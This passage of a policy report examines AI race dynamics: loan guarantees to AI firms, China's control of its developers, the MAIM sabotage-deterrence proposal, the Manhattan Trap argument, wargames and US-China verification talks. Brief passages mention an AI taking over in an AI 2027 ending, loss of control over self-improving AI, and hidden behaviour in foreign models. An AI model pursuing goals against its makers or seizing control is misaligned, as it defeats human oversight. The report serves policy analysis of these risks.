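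Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. He added that it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States that other companies would own. The previous month, OpenAI had written to the White House asking for a wider tax credit covering data centres, and for grants, loans or guarantees for manufacturers of the equipment that AI needs. These positions were consistent if OpenAI's own debts are separated from those of its suppliers. But a guarantee for a factory that makes OpenAI's chips would benefit OpenAI too, and the factory might fail if OpenAI stopped buying.

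Sacks's reasoning is sound if only one developer fails. If several failed together, their lenders, landlords and chip suppliers would all be in trouble at once, and the government would face great pressure to step in, whatever it had said beforehand. OpenAI alone had promised to spend about $1.4tn on computing over eight years. Lenders who suspect a rescue may already be charging too little for the risk, in which case they and the companies are benefiting from a government guarantee they don't pay for.

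Suppose the government guarantees $200bn of loans. Each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, and lenders recover 40% of what a failed borrower owes. The expected cost is

$200bn × 0.1 × 0.6 = $12bn.

American budget law requires agencies to record roughly this amount when they issue the guarantee. But companies that depend on the same customers and the same hopes tend to fail together, so the bill is more likely to be either almost nothing or as much as $120bn. The large bill would arrive in an AI slump, when tax revenue was also falling. The IMF calculates that if disappointment over AI cut American share prices by 20%, a measure of how high global public debt could get in a bad case within three years would rise by 2.4% of GDP.

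A government that borrows for AI in the hope of fast growth should be wary of also guaranteeing AI companies' loans, because it could lose money on both if AI falls short of expectations. It may already carry more of this risk than its budget shows. Bove reports that China's state-owned grid companies are spending 5tn yuan, about 4% of GDP, on an expansion for AI and data centres, and that Qatar's sovereign fund has announced an AI project worth 9% of that country's GDP. Moody's considers such projects an indirect but possibly serious danger to public finances.

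If a guarantee is still the best way to get a chip factory or a power station built, officials can limit the government's risk. They can charge a fee close to what private insurers would charge, cover only part of each loan so that lenders keep checking the borrower, and cap total guarantees across all AI companies instead of judging each deal alone. They should also prefer assets that would be useful without AI. A power station could still sell electricity to other customers in an AI slump, when three-year-old chips would be worth very little.

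## Predicting what other states will do

How much a government should spend on AI depends partly on how its rivals respond, as the contest models show. For the United States, China matters most, because its best AI models are only months behind American ones. The Chinese government already has strong control over its AI developers, but outsiders cannot infer from this how it would react to an American crash programme.

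### How China steers its developers

Some of Beijing's methods for steering companies are publicly documented, but outsiders often have to guess how it applies them.

| Method | On the record | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Party bodies | Companies with three or more Communist Party members are supposed to have a party branch | Whether branches influence the training or release of models |
| Shares and funds | A state-backed firm owns 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and chooses a director; a national AI fund began in 2025 with 60bn yuan ($8bn) | Whether officials use these holdings to direct research |
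| Travel | The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States | How many people this covers, and how strictly |
| Foreign sales | Beijing stopped Meta from buying an AI agent tool | Which other sales it would stop |
| Computing | The latest five-year plan covers government purchases and leasing of computing power | How much of it reaches frontier developers |

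The blocked sale of the tool Manus shows how far the state's influence extends, because its Chinese founders had already moved their company to Singapore. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* mentions the blocked sale.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider nationalisation only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan or a developer becoming indispensable and resisting official guidance. Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licences, compulsory access to models and control over computing power. Another such condition would be evidence that American developers had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. A successful American crash programme could provide that evidence and so prompt the Chinese state project that the programme's supporters feared.

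### Superintelligence or wide use

China's published AI policy aims mainly at wide use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race.

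China's chip purchases fit this view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can get under licence, because China is trying to build its own. A state sprinting for superintelligence would more likely buy every good chip it could. But Beijing may expect a long race, in which depending on American chips would be a weakness.

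Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek has long said that it aims for AGI. Companies' ambitions are not state policy, but the state could adopt them quickly. A secret government project would also leave few traces in published plans, though it would need data centres that satellites could see.

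Outsiders disagree about the military role of Chinese developers too. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, but an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the armed forces. China's army does want AI, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the army hopes to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

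The American and Chinese governments can also mistake each other's supervision of AI companies for preparation for war. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let private values limit national security. Many Americans assume that the Chinese state already effectively owns China's AI developers. To predict how Beijing will interpret a new American order, a US official could consider how Washington would interpret the same order from Beijing.

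### States without a leading developer

Most governments have no realistic chance of building the best model, so they are buying computing power and shares in AI companies instead. India is spending about $1.2bn on a national AI programme that rents chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. Britain plans to increase its public research computing twentyfold by 2030, and has set aside up to £500m for a unit that supports British AI companies. The European Union wants to raise €20bn for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Abu Dhabi is building a huge data-centre campus with American partners.

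The Fable 5 directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, showed that these investments protect against different dangers. Shares would have brought a foreign government dividends but no access to the models. A public data centre would have helped only if it already held the weights of another model it could run. A government that wants to keep essential services going therefore needs chips within its borders, an open-weight model installed on them, and staff who have practised switching over. That costs far less than building a frontier model, though the backup would be some months behind the best models.

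That backup may well be Chinese, and The Cairo Review expects the Fable 5 episode to increase foreign demand for Chinese open-weight models. China could then gain influence without having the best model. But a government that adopts Chinese models should test them for hidden behaviour, and Chinese companies may stop publishing the weights of new models.

Smaller states also have some influence over the race. Belfield notes that one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips, whereas nuclear suppliers' controlled goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips is Dutch, and the largest manufacturer of those chips is Taiwanese. A crash programme in Washington or Beijing would need Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation, or at least would be seriously set back by losing it.

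### Responses to a crash programme

| Response | When it would appeal to a rival | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Match the programme | It has the chips and thinks it can still win | Both sides spend more for similar odds |
| Steal the results | Security is weak and it has enough chips to run a stolen model | The copy soon falls behind |
| Sabotage the programme | It is losing and can act in secret | The damage may be brief, and the victim may retaliate |
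| Attack the data centres | It expects to lose everything otherwise | Nuclear war |
| Agree on limits | It fears the race more than it wants to win | It must be able to detect cheating |

A government could combine these responses. It could offer talks while its spies copied the other side's research, and build up its own programme in case both failed. Washington would then see signs of every response and might not know which one Beijing was relying on.

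States that feared a rival was about to become much stronger have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI would lead to such a war in present conditions. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over apparently harmless data centres. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An existing crisis, particularly one over Taiwan, would make this more likely.

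### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to prevent an AI race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

1. A state tries to get far ahead of everyone else, most likely by letting AI take over AI research.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the AI, it may dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone may suffer.
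3. The rivals therefore spy on the project and disable it if necessary. They could begin by secretly spoiling training runs, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally use missiles.
4. Because every state expects this, none starts a bid for dominance that others would not let it finish.

The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell one another what would provoke sabotage, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that states don't have to guess what their rivals are doing.

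The idea has strengths. Sabotage is much cheaper than a race, and a project's leaders could never be sure they had found every spy or doctored part. If Harris and Harris are right that a cheap attack can close a large data centre for six months, one attack could erase nearly all of a project's seven-month lead. The threat of sabotage might also deter a state that is not worried about losing control of AI but does not want to waste tens of billions of dollars.

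Detection is a serious weakness. Satellites can show that a data centre is large and uses a lot of power, but not whether the AI inside has started to design its successor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival's AI is dangerously speeding up its own development. Spies would raise the alarm in 80% of real cases, but also in 10% of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

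A state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong roughly 70% of the time. If it waited for stronger evidence, it would make fewer mistakes but might act too late.

States would also struggle to agree on a threshold. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, so a ban on using AI for AI research would be broken immediately. If the threshold were much later, such as when AI could do all the research without people, states might have only weeks to notice and respond. Breaches of a limit on the size of training runs would be easier to detect, but better algorithms would gradually make the limit meaningless. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because a state retaliates after a nuclear weapon has exploded, which it can usually detect, whereas under MAIM it must act before the harm happens, on evidence that the other side will dispute.

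The third problem is escalation. A cyberattack on a power station could also cut off hospitals, and a government whose main AI programme had just been ruined might not believe that the attacker would stop there. The attacker might also need to strike several times, because the developers would probably keep copies of the weights elsewhere and could start again. The threat may also encourage states to hide or bury their data centres, which would make detection harder still. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). MAIM's claim that a crash programme would attract attacks is more convincing than its claim that the threat of attack would stop every state from starting one.

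### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses that warning against the case for racing. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper accepts both premises and argues that, if they are true, racing is self-defeating.

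A rival that believed in the decisive advantage would see an American project as a threat to its existence. If the rival could steal the results, the United States would gain little of a lead. If it could not, it would have a reason to attack. The United States could avoid this dilemma if the rival did not understand what was at stake, if the project's progress could be hidden, or if the rival still expected to win. Katzke and Futerman reject the first possibility because an unaware rival would not be racing either, and the second because something so large would be hard to hide. The third requires a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety.

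Even without a war, the project would have to control its own AI, which is hardest when the AI's abilities grow as fast as they must to gain a decisive lead. A race to protect democracy might also end it at home, because whoever commanded an AI that could defeat foreign armies could probably overpower Congress and the courts too.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Write *q* for the chance that the rival holds back, and *W* for the value of racing alone. Holding back is the better choice if

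10*q* ≥ *W* × *q* + (1 − *q*), which means *q* ≥ 1/(11 − *W*).

With *W* at 2, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. But the result depends on their choice of *W*, the value of racing alone. If *W* is 9, the required chance rises to 50%, and if it is more than 10, the state should race even if it is certain that the rival will not. Katzke and Futerman have shown that states should take the dangers of racing into account, but not that those dangers always outweigh the prize.

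Their premises also leave other gaps. A government might race because it expects a rival to start taking superintelligence seriously later and wants to finish before then. Companies may develop superintelligence for profit even if no state wants to race. Real officials may also value victory more than a concern for survival would justify. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*'s warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

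The weakest step in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. They argue that the project would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. But in 2026 the companies that train the most capable models also sell them to millions of customers, and use many of the same data centres for both. They accept that control would become harder if training could be spread over many sites or needed much less computing. The argument is still a strong reply to anyone who says both that superintelligence would be decisive and that rivals will let America build it without resisting.

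### What people do when they play governments

Some researchers have studied these choices by watching people play *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The teams choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators decide the results. The game ends when somebody develops AI that transforms the world. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games played over four years for a 2024 paper. Agreements between states came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Katzke and Futerman report that states that had fallen behind in the game regularly went to war.

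*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, drew on about 25 exercises run by its own team. Players took roles such as the American president, China's leaders and the heads of AI companies, and someone played the AI, whose goals could differ from what its makers intended. In one of the scenario's two endings, the race continues and AI takes over. In the other, the United States slows down and later makes a deal with China.

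The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, runs exercises called *Infinite Potential*, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. In one, they face deadly cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI acting alone is responsible. The exercise tests how officials respond to a crisis more than whether they would start a race.

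None of these games can show how likely a war or a takeover is. The designers decide beforehand whether superintelligence is decisive and how well sabotage works, and both choices affect what sensible players do. People who volunteer for such games may worry about AI more than most officials do, and they face no real retaliation if they attack. There are also few games to learn from. If 10 of 43 games had ended in an attack (an invented figure), the true rate within the game could plausibly be from 13% to 38%, and the rate among real governments could be outside that range.

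The games are better at revealing gaps in a plan. If players in a crisis ask whom to call in Beijing and nobody can tell them, a real government may not know either. Organisers can also change one rule at a time, such as how quickly each side detects cheating, and see whether players act differently.

### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments have started to deal with that gap. In 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and Bessent said it would seek to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". That aim would be hard to reconcile with China's open-weight models, which anyone can download.

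China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade consultations in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

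On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning system could still help without those details, but officials might lose hours deciding whether an event was serious enough to report.

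The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a much narrower promise, since it might allow a drone to choose its own target. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. In public remarks reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked more generally that AI always remain under human control.

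The competition has continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip dispute remains unresolved and that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Trump's claim that both leaders want regulations, but VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". The presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

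In June, The Cairo Review predicted that the talks would produce narrow understandings while the main competition went on, and so far they have gone much that way. It suggests that the talks cover dangerous abilities, notice before risky releases, theft of weights and communication in a crisis. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has gone further, suggesting a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, possibly with China as a member. Neither government has agreed to limit its spending or the size of its training runs.

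### What each side would have to verify

Either country could safely spend less only if it knew that the other was not using the pause to get ahead. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how much assurance that might take. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it chooses to build. Inspections would change that choice if they cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, even if they could not rule one out.

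Washington would need to know how many advanced chips China has, including those that Chinese companies make, rent abroad or smuggle. It would also need evidence that nobody was using a large number of them for a secret training run. China would need to know the same about the United States, including its classified sites. China would also have to check private American companies, because a cut in the American government's AI budget would mean little while four companies were spending about $730bn a year. Beijing would probably also want a promise that Washington would not tighten chip controls during the pause.

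Belfield describes tools that could help. Companies would tell their government about large training runs in advance, and data-centre owners would report how customers used the chips. A register could list each chip by its own number, and inspectors could check at random that owners still had their chips. An auditor could also send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a secret training run. The auditor would not learn what the chip was calculating.

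Random checks can work even if inspectors visit few sites. Suppose a country declares 1,000 data halls and hides a training run in 20 of them. Inspectors who visit 100 at random have an 88% chance of entering at least one of the 20. But they have no chance of finding a hall that the country never declared, so they would also need satellite images, electricity records and people willing to report cheating.

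Both governments would worry about what the inspectors might learn. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Inspectors in an American data centre might discover weaknesses that would help China sabotage it. The governments could reduce this problem by keeping military AI and the largest training runs in separate buildings, or by using machines that report only whether a limit has been broken.

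Verification will probably get harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available computers, which no register could track. Even before then, each side would have to detect cheating early enough to respond. If a country trained in secret for six months at the recent pace of progress, it would gain about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. If the other country then needed six months to restart its own programme, it could fall 14 points behind, and further if AI had begun to speed up research. An agreement might therefore let both sides keep their staff and data centres ready to restart, even though this would save less money and make cheating easier.

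Before trying to limit spending, the two governments could take the much smaller step of declaring the power use and number of chips at a few large data centres. Each could check the other's figures against satellite images and electricity records. Neither would have to reveal its models, and each would learn whether the other's declarations were honest before relying on them for anything important.
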